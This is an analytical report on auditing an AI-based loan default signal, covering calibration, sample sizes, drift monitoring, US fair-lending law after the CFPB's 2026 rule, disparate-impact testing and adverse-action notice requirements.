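A signal can be well calibrated and still be useless. If 10% of borrowers default, a supplier could send 0.10 for every applicant and pass the calibration test, but the signal wouldn't help the lender tell good applicants from bad ones. The Brier score penalizes both poor calibration and failure to distinguish between applicants. A signal of 0.20 scores 0.64 if the borrower defaults and 0.04 if the borrower repays, and lower is better. Sending 0.10 for everyone would average 0.09, so a signal must score below 0.09 on these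 borrowers to improve on the overall default rate.

### Comparing the signal with a simpler one

The overall default rate is the easiest benchmark to beat. A harder one is the plain average of the same ten judges, which the auditor can calculate from the judge-level logs. Because the signal and this average use the same estimates, any difference between them comes from the combining rule. The auditor should also compare the signal with the most accurate single judge and a simple model of the lender's own.

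Suppose the signal's Brier score is better than the plain average's by 0.004 over 400 loans, and the differences on individual loans have a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard error of the average difference is 0.08/√400 = 0.004, as large as the advantage. The true difference could plausibly lie between 0.004 in favour of the plain average and 0.012 in favour of the signal, so 400 loans are too few to tell which is better.

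The auditor can work out in advance how many cases would be enough:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.08/0.004)² ≈ 3,100

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage of 0.004. With 400 loans, the power is only about 17%. If the true advantage were 0.002, the auditor would need about 12,500 loans for 80% power, four times as many as for 0.004. The lender would still have to decide whether an improvement that small was worth the supplier's price.

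*Getting more wisdom from the crowd* offers a test for a closely related decision, whether a firm has enough past judgments to trust a weighted average over the plain one. The answer depends on the number of judgments from each judge and on the judges' biases, variances and correlations. In simulations, the test gave better guidance than cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a rule to part of the data and checks it on the rest. An auditor can also use the test to plan how much data to collect.

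### A trial of 516 combining rules

Suppliers can often give a plausible reason why their rule should beat a plain average. In *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms*, König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues (2026) tested such expectations. They invited research teams to submit rules for combining forecasts and received 516 rules from 129 teams. They ran every rule on the same forecasts, which came from 1,182 people and covered economics, politics, climate and sports over six months. They registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to report only the flattering results.

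The share of rules that significantly beat the plain average and the median varied across the four domains, and the gains over these benchmarks were largest in politics and climate. Rules that had done well were also more likely to keep doing well in those two domains than in economics and sports, so a good record over one period is better evidence of future performance in some fields than in others.

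The teams were overconfident about their own rules and everyone else's. No feature of the rules or the researchers consistently predicted accuracy, although the teams had expected various features of the rules to do so. The main exception was that rules that used past outcomes, usually to measure forecasters' earlier errors or to train a model, tended to be more accurate in politics and climate. These results conflict with earlier evidence that certain ways of weighting forecasters help. König-Kersting and colleagues take this as a sign that methods that succeed in one study may fail in another.

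A supplier's explanation of why its secret rule should work, or its confidence that it does, is therefore weak evidence. The study's four domains did not include lending, so its results don't show whether this supplier's rule works. But a lender has thousands of past outcomes, which give a fitted rule a better chance of working than it would have in a field with few. The lender should ask whether the supplier used outcomes to set the weights, then check whether the rule's advantage holds in at least two separate periods.

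If the signal is accurate, the choice of judges may explain more of that accuracy than the rule for combining their judgments. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared prediction markets, where people bet on events, with polls that collect and combine people's forecasts. Choosing elite forecasters over less accomplished ones improved accuracy substantially more than choosing between a market and a poll. Adding more judges may not help much. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2026), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, found that 5 to 10 representative forecasters gave most of the benefit of averaging economists' forecasts of growth and inflation. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) says more generally that a crowd's accuracy is an empirical matter that depends on its members, how one asks for their judgments and how one combines the answers.

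### When a supplier reports only its best result

Trying many rules and reporting the best one can make a worthless rule look good. Suppose a supplier tests 20 rules that are all exactly as accurate as the plain average, each on a different set of 400 loans. With a standard error of 0.004, the best-scoring rule will appear better by about 0.007 on average. Testing all 20 on the same loans would usually reduce the effect but wouldn't remove it.

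This problem was central to a dispute over a public ranking of AI models. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows visitors two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and lets them vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and the strength of its opponents. These scores are a decision signal that combines the judgments of a very large number of people.

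*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about 2 million of these contests and 243 models. Some developers had privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and then published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 over the same three months. To see how much luck could affect scores, the researchers submitted one model twice under different labels. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

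The researchers also found that Arena almost never showed voters 205 of the 243 models, which in practice retired them, but officially listed only 47 as retired. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and the paper discloses this interest.

The size of the advantage from private testing is uncertain. The paper puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores unrelated to its own data. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It also denied favouring large developers, saying that a policy it had published in March 2024 let any developer test as many versions as capacity allowed.

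Arena correctly pointed out that the two identical models' margins of error overlapped, but this doesn't answer the objection. A developer that can pick the highest of several uncertain scores benefits from the uncertainty, even when every score is within its margin of error.

The ranked model may also not have been the one people could use. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operator wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its ranked version of Llama 4 was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A lender could face the same problem if a supplier used one version of its signal for the sales trial and another for the paid service.

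Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions privately and sends those results only to the developer. But if a developer later releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the public score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Arena had originally planned to do this only when a developer tested more than ten versions at once. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models and a log of changes to its method, and it has published the code that calculates the rankings.

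Fresh votes are a good way to correct lucky scores, because the developer chose the version before anyone cast them. They don't help if the developer tuned the model to please Arena's voters instead of making it more useful, since new voters may have the same tastes. An auditor of the loan signal can likewise ask the supplier how many rules it tried, have it commit to one, and test that rule only on loans whose outcomes become known later.

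### A supervisory test with fixed consequences

SR 26-2 lets each bank set its own limits for acceptable performance and doesn't prescribe what happens when a model exceeds them. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, sets stricter rules for banks' market-risk models. A bank that uses its own model to calculate its required capital must estimate each day the loss it should exceed on only 1% of days. Any day with a larger loss counts as an exception. The Committee's *Internal models approach* sorts the number of exceptions in 250 trading days into three zones, often called traffic lights.

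The zones determine a multiplier for the bank's capital requirement. The last two columns of the table come from probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. They show how often an accurate model would fall in each zone, and how often a model would if losses exceeded its estimate on 3% of days.

| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier | Accurate model | Model with 3% exceptions |
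|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 | 2.7% | 13.8% |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 | 0.3% | 14.0% |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

If the multiplier applies to a risk measure of $100 million, a fifth exception raises the capital requirement from $150 million to $170 million. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier or may forbid the bank to use the model. The bank must also document and explain every exception. If it can't calculate the estimate or the result for a day, that day counts as an exception, so the bank gains nothing from missing data.

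The Committee uses three zones because no single cut-off works well. A limit of five exceptions would reject 10.8% of accurate models but accept 43.9% of models whose loss estimates are exceeded on 2% of days. The amber zone lets the supervisor increase the capital requirement while the bank gathers more information about the model.

A lender could set up a similar test for its signal. If it applied the Committee's probabilities to 400 independent loans with signals near 0.10, the amber zone would start at 50 defaults and the red zone at 64. The earlier result of 58 defaults is three standard deviations too high, but it would still be amber because the Committee reserves red for results that an accurate model would almost never produce. The lender might have loan officers review applications with signals near 0.10 when the result is amber and suspend automatic decisions when it is red. It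 should write down these responses before the results arrive.

The lender would need two changes to the Basel design. The market-risk test counts only losses that are too large, so a model that greatly exaggerates risk stays in the green zone. A loan signal that is too high leads the lender to refuse good borrowers, so the lender's test also needs a lower limit. A bank also gets a new trading result every day, while the lender must wait a year for results on each group of loans, and the supplier may have changed the signal by then.

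### Monitoring for unannounced changes

The lender can detect such changes without waiting for outcomes by resubmitting the same old applications every month. It might choose 200, including plenty with signals near 0.18. Because language models' answers vary, it should first submit the set several times in one week to measure the normal variation. If the change on a single application has a standard deviation of 0.02, the average change over 200 applications has a standard error of about 0.0014. A shift of 0.005 in the average would then be clearly larger than normal variation.

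The lender should also check the signal for each file, because a new model might raise half of the signals and lower the other half, leaving the average unchanged. The lender should not tell the supplier which files belong to the set, because the supplier could then treat them differently or return stored answers. If human underwriters will read the files, a trusted intermediary could mix them with genuine applications.

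Frozen cases reveal changes in the supplier's system but not in the applicants. To detect changes in the applicants, lenders often use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of applicants in each band of signals now with the share in an earlier period. For each band, the auditor subtracts the old share from the new one and multiplies the result by ln(new share/old share). The PSI is the sum of these products over all bands.

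| Signal band | Old share | New share | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0.000 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little has changed, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher is a major shift. Some lenders use 0.20 instead of 0.25. These limits are credit-scoring conventions, not derived from a statistical test, and they stay the same regardless of the number of applicants or bands. With ten bands and only 100 applicants in each period, chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.18. With three bands and 5,000 applicants in each period, chance would rarely produce more than 0.003, so a value of 0.063 would be clear evidence of a change.

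The usual PSI limits also don't depend on how the lender uses the signal. Suppose the high band contains everyone at 0.18 or above. With 20,000 applications a year, refusals would rise from 4,000 to 6,000, but the PSI of 0.063 would still count as stable. The lender should therefore set its own limit on changes in the refusal rate and use the PSI only as a supplement.

When the PSI rises, the frozen cases help explain why. If their signals have shifted too, the supplier has probably changed a judge or the combining rule. If they haven't, it's more likely that different people are applying, perhaps because of a new advertising campaign. The signal may still be accurate for the new applicants, but the lender can't assume so until it has their outcomes. During a recession, the same kinds of people may apply and receive the same signals as before while far more of them default. Neither the PSI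 nor the frozen cases would show this, so the lender also needs to track early signs of trouble, such as the share of new borrowers who miss one of their first three payments.

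## Testing for discrimination under credit law

A signal can predict defaults well and still lead a lender to discriminate. The main US law against this is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or have exercised certain consumer rights. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B, which contains a standard for validating credit scores.

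### The validation standard in Regulation B

The standard exists because ECOA treats age as a special case. A lender may use age to predict repayment, but only in a scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The CFPB defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant and the transaction. To meet the standard, the system must also satisfy four conditions.

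| Condition | Would the loan signal meet it? |
|---|---|
| Its data come from comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period | Probably not. Even if the supplier fitted the weights to past loans, the judges' own estimates don't come from such a comparison |
| Its developer built it to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests | Probably, for the signal as a whole |
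| Its developer used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it | Doubtful for a plain average of ten opinions |
| Someone revalidates it periodically and adjusts it to keep it predictive | Only partly. The lender can test the signal, but only the supplier can adjust the rule |

The four underwriters also make it hard to call the evaluation mechanical. The loan signal is therefore probably a "judgmental system", Regulation B's term for any system that doesn't meet all four conditions. The lender may still use it, but may consider age only to assess something relevant to repayment, such as whether an applicant close to retirement will have enough income. Even a system that meets all four conditions can't count age against applicants aged 62 or older, and can't use any other protected characteristic as a variable.

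A lender can easily break this restriction by accident, because a language model may use a date of birth in the file. The lender should remove dates of birth before the judges see the files, along with clues such as the year an applicant left school. It can then test whether a remaining clue affects the judgments by submitting the same files with only that clue changed.

A lender may buy a qualifying system from a supplier, but must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. A system that fails this validation stops qualifying for that lender, even if it still qualifies for others, so a supplier's certificate of compliance isn't enough. The CFPB sets no interval for revalidation in the official commentary now in force, which the Federal Reserve republishes as *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*. The bureau suggests checking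 the delinquency rate in each band of scores, or whether the applicant population has changed. Lenders would run these calibration and population-stability checks anyway.

Regulation B is binding, unlike SR 26-2, but a lender that doesn't want to use age loses little by failing its standard. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages, have to follow a fuller process for the credit scores they require from lenders. The regulation on eCFR divides that process into four phases, including an assessment of the score and a separate business assessment.

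### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as when a lender asks Black applicants for more documents than white applicants in the same position. Under the commentary, this is illegal whether or not anyone consciously meant to discriminate. The CFPB warns that it can occur when staff use discretion alongside a score, such as when a loan officer reviews applications near the threshold.

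An auditor can test for disparate treatment with matched pairs. Suppose the auditor submits 300 loan files twice, changing only the applicant's name from one more common among white Americans to one more common among Black Americans. If the differences between paired signals have a standard deviation of 0.03, the average difference has a standard error of 0.03/√300, or about 0.0017. An average increase of 0.006 would be about 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence that the name affects the signal. The auditor should also count how many pairs fall on opposite sides of the 0.18 threshold.

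The same method also works for auditing people's decisions. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which the CFPB and the Justice Department had Black and white testers pose as well-qualified small-business owners at banks. Across 100 visits to 23 institutions, the Black testers received less encouragement to apply than the white testers.

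Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face has an unjustified worse effect on a protected group. For example, a lender that ignores non-taxable income applies the same rule to everyone but may reject more people who live on disability benefits. Regulation B used to have a three-step test for such cases. First, the challenger had to show that the practice had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group. The lender could then defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need. The practice could still be illegal if a less harmful one would reasonably have met that need as well.

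### The 2026 rule and the case against it

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed that test from Regulation B, effective 21 July. The regulation now states that ECOA doesn't provide for disparate-impact claims. It still forbids neutral criteria designed or applied as proxies to intentionally advantage or disadvantage a protected group. If a language model penalises applicants from certain neighbourhoods and nobody intended it, Regulation B may no longer prohibit this, even if most of those affected are Black.

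The CFPB argues mainly from statutory wording in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which announced the rule. The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that courts must read a statute as covering disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and this reading fits its purpose. The Fair Housing Act has such a phrase, "otherwise make unavailable", but ECOA only forbids creditors to "discriminate" against applicants "on the basis of" the listed characteristics. The CFPB says the old test relied solely on ECOA's legislative history, mainly congressional committee reports from the 1970s, which it considers much weaker evidence than the text.

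The CFPB was also concerned that lenders trying to avoid disparate-impact liability might adjust their policies because of their racial effects, which could itself be unconstitutional. It said this liability might also burden the developers and users of AI models that could expand access to credit.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington on 27 May. They argue that "on the basis of" is the phrase the Supreme Court used in 1971 when it recognised disparate impact in employment law, and that Congress had that case in mind. They add that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. The CFPB replies that the 1971 decision used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, and that the actions of later Congresses can't override the text.

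The hardest precedent for the CFPB to distinguish is the Supreme Court's ruling on another section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgage lending. That section forbids discrimination "because of" race and doesn't mention effects, yet the Court held that it allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB argues that the section's exemption for property appraisers would be pointless without such claims, and that ECOA has no equivalent. The distinction is reasonable, but the Court explained this part of its decision only briefly, so judges could disagree about how far the ruling extends.

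Lower courts haven't settled the question either. By the CFPB's count, two appeals courts had accepted disparate impact under ECOA and two had assumed it without deciding. Neither of the two that accepted it analysed the statute's wording, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of their decisions on other grounds.

The challengers' case is stronger when they attack the CFPB's evidence. They say the agency gave no example of a lender that had balanced its approvals by race in the fifty years under the old test. They also cite industry groups' concerns that lenders will stop looking for disparities because they fear the agency will treat any correction as disparate treatment. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis and say they have already lost work. They have a commercial interest in the old rule, but lost sales are also a sign that some lenders are testing less.

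The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. Judge Beryl Howell set deadlines of 29 September for the plaintiffs' motion, 10 November for the government's response and own motion, 22 December for the plaintiffs' reply and 12 January 2027 for the government's final brief (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). A decision is unlikely before then. According to the same article, an appeal is expected and the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) is more cautious about predicting what courts will do.

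The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second lawsuit in Boston's federal district on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Two courts could therefore reach different answers about the same rule.

### What still applies to a lender

Removing disparate impact from Regulation B didn't remove it from other laws.

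| Legal basis | Position in December 2026 | Does it cover the loan signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment under ECOA | Still illegal | Yes |
| Disparate impact under Regulation B | Removed in July; lawsuits pending | No, while the rule stands |
| Private disparate-impact suit under ECOA itself | Unsettled, since courts have the last word on what a statute means | Possibly |
| Disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act | Recognised by the Supreme Court in 2015 | Only for loans connected with housing |
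| State discrimination law | Varies; some states recognise disparate impact | Depends on the state |

The Fair Housing Act does not cover most of the personal loans in the example, but it does cover loans for buying, repairing or improving a home, even without a mortgage. The lender therefore needs to know how applicants plan to use the money. Private plaintiffs and state officials are now more likely than federal agencies to bring a challenge. A 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and the National Fair Housing Alliance told Good Morning America that the administration had halved staffing in part of the housing department.

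Someone who sues under ECOA could argue that the CFPB has misread the Act, and could cite a 1982 decision by the federal appeals court for the western states. The lender may still have a defence, because ECOA protects creditors from civil liability for what they do in good faith under an official interpretation, such as the new commentary. It is less clear how much this protection would help a lender that knew about a large gap and did nothing, and the protection would not apply to a claim under state law.

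One anonymous commenter told the CFPB that the change was unlikely to alter how banks organise their fair-lending programmes, because they would still face state enforcement and private claims. That seems right for a national mortgage lender. A lender that makes only unsecured loans, in states whose laws don't recognise disparate impact, has much less legal reason to keep testing, though it may still want to know if it is turning away people who would have repaid.

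### Estimating who belongs to which group

Regulation B generally prevents lenders from asking personal-loan applicants about their race, so an auditor has to estimate it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines an applicant's surname with their address. For each racial group, the auditor multiplies the share of people with that surname who belong to the group by the share of the group's national population that lives in the applicant's area. The auditor then divides each product by the sum of all the products to get the probability that the applicant belongs to that group.

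Suppose 50% of people with a certain surname are Black, 45% are white and 5% belong to other groups, and the applicant's area contains three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population or the other groups. Multiplying the surname percentages by weights of 3, 1 and 1 gives 1.50, 0.45 and 0.05, which add up to 2.00. The applicant's probability of being Black is 1.50 divided by 2.00, or 75%.

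Mistakes in estimating applicants' race usually make a gap in approval rates look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. One in five applicants whom the auditor classifies as Black is actually white, and one in twenty classified as white is actually Black. If the misclassified applicants are approved at the same rate as the rest of their actual group, the auditor will find approval rates of 59.1% for white applicants and 45.6% for Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate will then appear to be 0.77, when it is actually 0.70.

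The error can also make a gap look larger. White applicants whom the method classifies as Black tend to live in mostly Black areas, which may be poorer. If the lender approves only 30% of these applicants, the estimated approval rate for Black applicants falls to 39.6%, below the true 42%. So an auditor can't assume that the real gap is at least as large as the estimated one.

The auditor can count an applicant with a 75% probability of being Black as three quarters of a Black applicant and one quarter of someone else, instead of assigning everyone to one group. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off but not the problem with neighbourhoods. If the lender also makes mortgages, it has to ask those applicants about their race, which allows a better check. The auditor can run the same method on the mortgage files and see how far the estimated gap is from the real one.

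Several lenders' groups asked the CFPB to confirm that such estimates were still permitted. The agency declined because it thought the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It did not ban the method or promise that using it was safe. A cautious lender can have a separate team or outside auditor hold the estimates, so that no one deciding on an individual loan sees them. It should also take legal advice on how to record the results.

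### Comparing approval rates

Suppose the auditor tests the loan signal on the 4,500 first-time borrowers who applied last year, a group the lender approves less often than its other customers. For simplicity, assume the auditor knows each applicant's race and all are white or Black. The lender approved 2,400 of the 4,000 white applicants (60%) and 210 of the 500 Black applicants (42%). The ratio of the Black approval rate to the white approval rate is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70.

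Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible disparate impact. Federal agencies adopted this rule of thumb in 1978 for hiring tests, and it has never been a legal limit in lending. A lender can still be liable if its ratio is above 0.80, and can have a good defence if it is lower.

The rule also does not account for chance, so the auditor should calculate a confidence interval for the ratio. For these 4,500 applicants, the 95% interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.78, entirely below 0.80. With a tenth as many applicants and the same approval rates, it would run from about 0.50 to 0.98. That range includes 0.80, so the auditor would need more data.

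High approval rates can hide a large difference in refusals. If a lender approves 95% of one group and 85% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.89, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. But the lender refuses the second group three times as often, at 15% compared with 5%. An auditor should report the ratios for both approvals and refusals.

### Finding where the gap comes from

A low ratio doesn't explain itself. The gap could come from the cut-off, the weights, particular judges, or real differences in the applicants' finances.

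The cut-off is the easiest part to check, because the auditor can recalculate every decision at different values. Suppose that with a cut-off of 0.22 instead of 0.18, the lender would approve 68% of white applicants and 54% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black approval rate to the white approval rate would rise to 0.79, but the lender would be making riskier loans. To separate the effect of the cut-off from the effects of the weights and the judges, the auditor should keep total approvals at 2,610 while changing the weights or the judges.

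Next, the auditor can remove each judge in turn, adjusting the threshold to keep the number of approvals the same. Suppose removing any one language model changes the ratio by less than 0.02, but removing all six raises it to 0.94. Because the models share the pattern, an auditor who tested them only one at a time would wrongly clear all six. This is a real risk because language models often make the same errors.

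The auditor then needs to know whether the models estimate the difference in risk accurately. Suppose the lender has made 400 loans to Black borrowers for whom the models' average estimate was about 0.20, so about 80 loans would be expected to default. If only 56 did, which is three standard deviations fewer, while about 80 of 400 similar loans to white borrowers defaulted, the models are overstating the risk for Black borrowers. If about 80 loans in each group defaulted, the lender would have a stronger case that the gap reflects real differences in risk. These results don't cover applicants the lender refused.

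If the models overstate the risk, the auditor can change one detail at a time to find out why. The signal might rise when the address changes but not when the job title does. Telling the models to ignore the address may not be enough, so the lender should remove it from the input.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is a different model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. The simplest way to look for one for the loan signal is to vary the models' share of the total weight, now 60%. The table shows invented results for four weightings, each with a threshold that approves 2,610 people. Ranking accuracy is the AUROC on 5,000 past loans with known outcomes, where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect.

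| Models' total weight | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (now) | 60.0% | 42.0% | 0.70 | 0.742 |
| 50% | 59.5% | 46.0% | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| 40% | 59.0% | 50.0% | 0.85 | 0.739 |
| 0% | 58.4% | 54.8% | 0.94 | 0.704 |

Giving the models 40% of the weight raises the ratio above four fifths and lowers ranking accuracy by 0.003. Removing the models altogether lowers accuracy by over twelve times as much. The models contribute useful information even though they overstate the risk for one group.

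The lender must use the same weights and threshold for everyone. Setting a more generous threshold for Black applicants could raise the ratio to 1, but it would be disparate treatment. The auditor uses race only to compare finished models, and race is never an input to the signal.

The best of many weightings may have done best by luck, so it needs a second test on applications not used in the search. A supplier that won't reveal its weights can run the search itself, but the auditor should then choose the applications for the second test.

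### How much accuracy a lender must give up

When the law requires a lender to search for fairer models, nobody disputes that it should prefer the fairer of two equally accurate ones, but people disagree about whether it must accept a small loss of accuracy. Under Regulation B's old wording, the test was whether a less harmful practice could "reasonably" meet the lender's need "as well". The regulation never gave a figure for an acceptable loss, so a lender can stress "as well" and reject any model below 0.742, while an applicant's lawyer can stress "reasonably" and call a loss of 0.003 trivial.

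One proposal is to accept any alternative whose accuracy lies within the statistical uncertainty of the current model's. If 10% of the 5,000 past loans defaulted, the 95% interval around 0.742 runs from about 0.716 to 0.768, so an alternative at 0.739 would pass. But so would one at 0.720, which might be a serious loss of accuracy. The interval widens with fewer loans, so a lender with less data would have to accept less accurate models.

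Testing the difference directly is more precise, because both weightings rank the same loans. If their errors correlate at 0.98, the difference has a standard error of about 0.0026. A loss of 0.003 is slightly larger than one standard error, so it could be due to chance. With ten times as many loans, the same loss would be statistically significant but would matter no more to the business.

Money is a better measure of the lender's loss than ranking accuracy, which is harder to interpret because it also counts the order of applicants far from the threshold, where a change does not affect the decision. Suppose the fairer weighting leads to 5 more defaults among the 2,610 loans, and each costs the lender $7,000. The lender would lose $35,000 a year on about $31 million of lending. It can decide whether that is reasonable, and a court or regulator can follow the argument. Before the search begins,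 the lender should set the largest loss it would accept.

The challengers of the 2026 rule argue that credit isn't zero-sum, since approving one creditworthy applicant doesn't require a lender to refuse another. This is true of a lender with money to spare but not of one with a fixed budget. In the table, the auditor held the number of approvals constant, so moving from 60% to 40% gives loans to 40 more Black applicants and 40 fewer white applicants. If the lender can lend slightly more, it can approve the 40 extra Black applicants without approving fewer white applicants, though at some additional risk.

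The CFPB's constitutional objection also bears on this choice. The agency thinks lenders that compare models by their racial results may make decisions because of race. The challengers reply that removing an unnecessary barrier helps everyone who faces it, whatever their race. Their reply is most convincing when the auditor has found a specific error, such as the models' overstated risk, and corrects it for everyone, and less so when a lender searches thousands of models and picks one only because of its ratio.

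### The Federal Reserve's own credit score

In 2003 Congress asked the Federal Reserve to study how credit scoring affected different groups. The Fed's 2007 *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects on the Availability and Affordability of Credit* used about 300,000 anonymous credit records from the credit bureau TransUnion, for June 2003 and again for December 2004. The researchers matched these with Social Security records, which include race, sex and date of birth. This let them avoid much of the error in guessing race from names and addresses.

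The researchers had two commercial credit scores for each person in their sample but couldn't examine the formulas, so they built their own score. From 312 items in the credit records, they chose 19 that predicted serious delinquency. To test whether any of the 19 did so only because it stood in for a protected characteristic, they refitted the model in ways that removed the influence of race, for example by using only non-Hispanic white people's records. An item that had been standing in for race should then have lost much of its predictive power.

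The researchers found no sign that the items were proxies for race, ethnicity or sex. Some, especially those about the length of a person's credit history, were partly proxies for age, which made older people's scores slightly lower and younger people's somewhat higher. They concluded that dropping these items would make the scores less accurate, because the items were also strong predictors apart from their link to age.

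The gaps between groups were still large. One of the commercial scores, expressed as a percentile of the whole population, averaged about 54 for non-Hispanic white people, 38 for Hispanic people and 26 for Black people. A model can therefore be free of racial proxies and still produce very different approval rates. Black borrowers also defaulted more often than their scores predicted, while recent immigrants defaulted less often. The error for immigrants suggests that scores can be too low for people whose credit files are short for reasons unrelated to risk.

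The study tested an imitation of the commercial scores, built from similar data, so it didn't settle whether the scores themselves were free of proxies. It also didn't examine the weights and cut-offs through which each lender turns score gaps into differences in lending.

### The monitorship of Upstart

Upstart, an online lender, uses machine learning to assess borrowers for its partner banks, and its model has used information about education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared offers to hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid almost $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. The test covered only a few institutions, so it couldn't show how the model treated Black applicants in general.

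In December 2020 Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine the model as an independent monitor. The Legal Defense Fund now represents the plaintiffs in the second lawsuit against the CFPB. Relman Colfax published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024. It had access that an outside researcher would lack. It followed the three steps of the old disparate-impact test, comparing results between groups, asking whether the model served a legitimate purpose and searching for alternatives.

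The monitor found that Upstart approved Black applicants less often than white applicants, by a margin that was statistically and practically significant. It then looked for versions of Upstart's model that would narrow this gap. Upstart and the monitor could not agree on whether the alternatives were accurate enough to use. A small loss of accuracy that the monitor considered tolerable could matter to Upstart, which competes on how well it predicts defaults.

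The monitor could not impose an alternative because the arrangement was voluntary, and it ended with the disagreement unresolved. A lender that commissions a similar audit of the loan signal can avoid this by specifying in the contract the largest loss of accuracy it will accept and who decides if the parties disagree.

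## What to tell the people affected, the buyers and the public

After an audit, a lender may know which judges raised a signal, how often the signal is wrong and for whom. A refused applicant mainly needs the reasons for the refusal and a way to challenge it. A lender thinking of buying the signal needs to know how well it would work on its own applicants, and the public needs enough information to judge whether lenders should use it.

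### What US law requires after a refusal

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the part of Regulation B that governs adverse-action notices, requires a lender to tell an applicant the result within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific, principal reasons or explain how the applicant can get them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

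The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this rule, adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender has to list every principal reason, even one such as "age of automobile" that the applicant may not see as relevant to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can list "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant moved too recently. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

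Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit report must also disclose any credit score it used, the range of possible scores and the key factors. The Act defines key factors as the elements that lowered the person's score, in order of importance. The list normally stops at four, but the lender adds the number of recent inquiries if that was also a key factor. The CFPB doesn't accept key factors as a substitute for the reasons required by Regulation B, because they explain the score rather than the refusal. For example, if a lender refuses someone with an excellent score because their income is too low, only the Regulation B reasons would show this.

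It is unclear whether the loan signal of 0.20 is itself a credit score under the Act. The definition covers numbers from "a statistical tool or modeling system" that lenders use to predict default, and a supplier could argue that an average of ten opinions comes from neither. The definition also excludes some ratings based on more than credit information, and the loan signal is based partly on income and employment. If the signal is a credit score, the Act voids any contract clause that forbids the lender to disclose it. A lender that can't be sure of this protection should get the supplier's written permission to tell applicants their signal.

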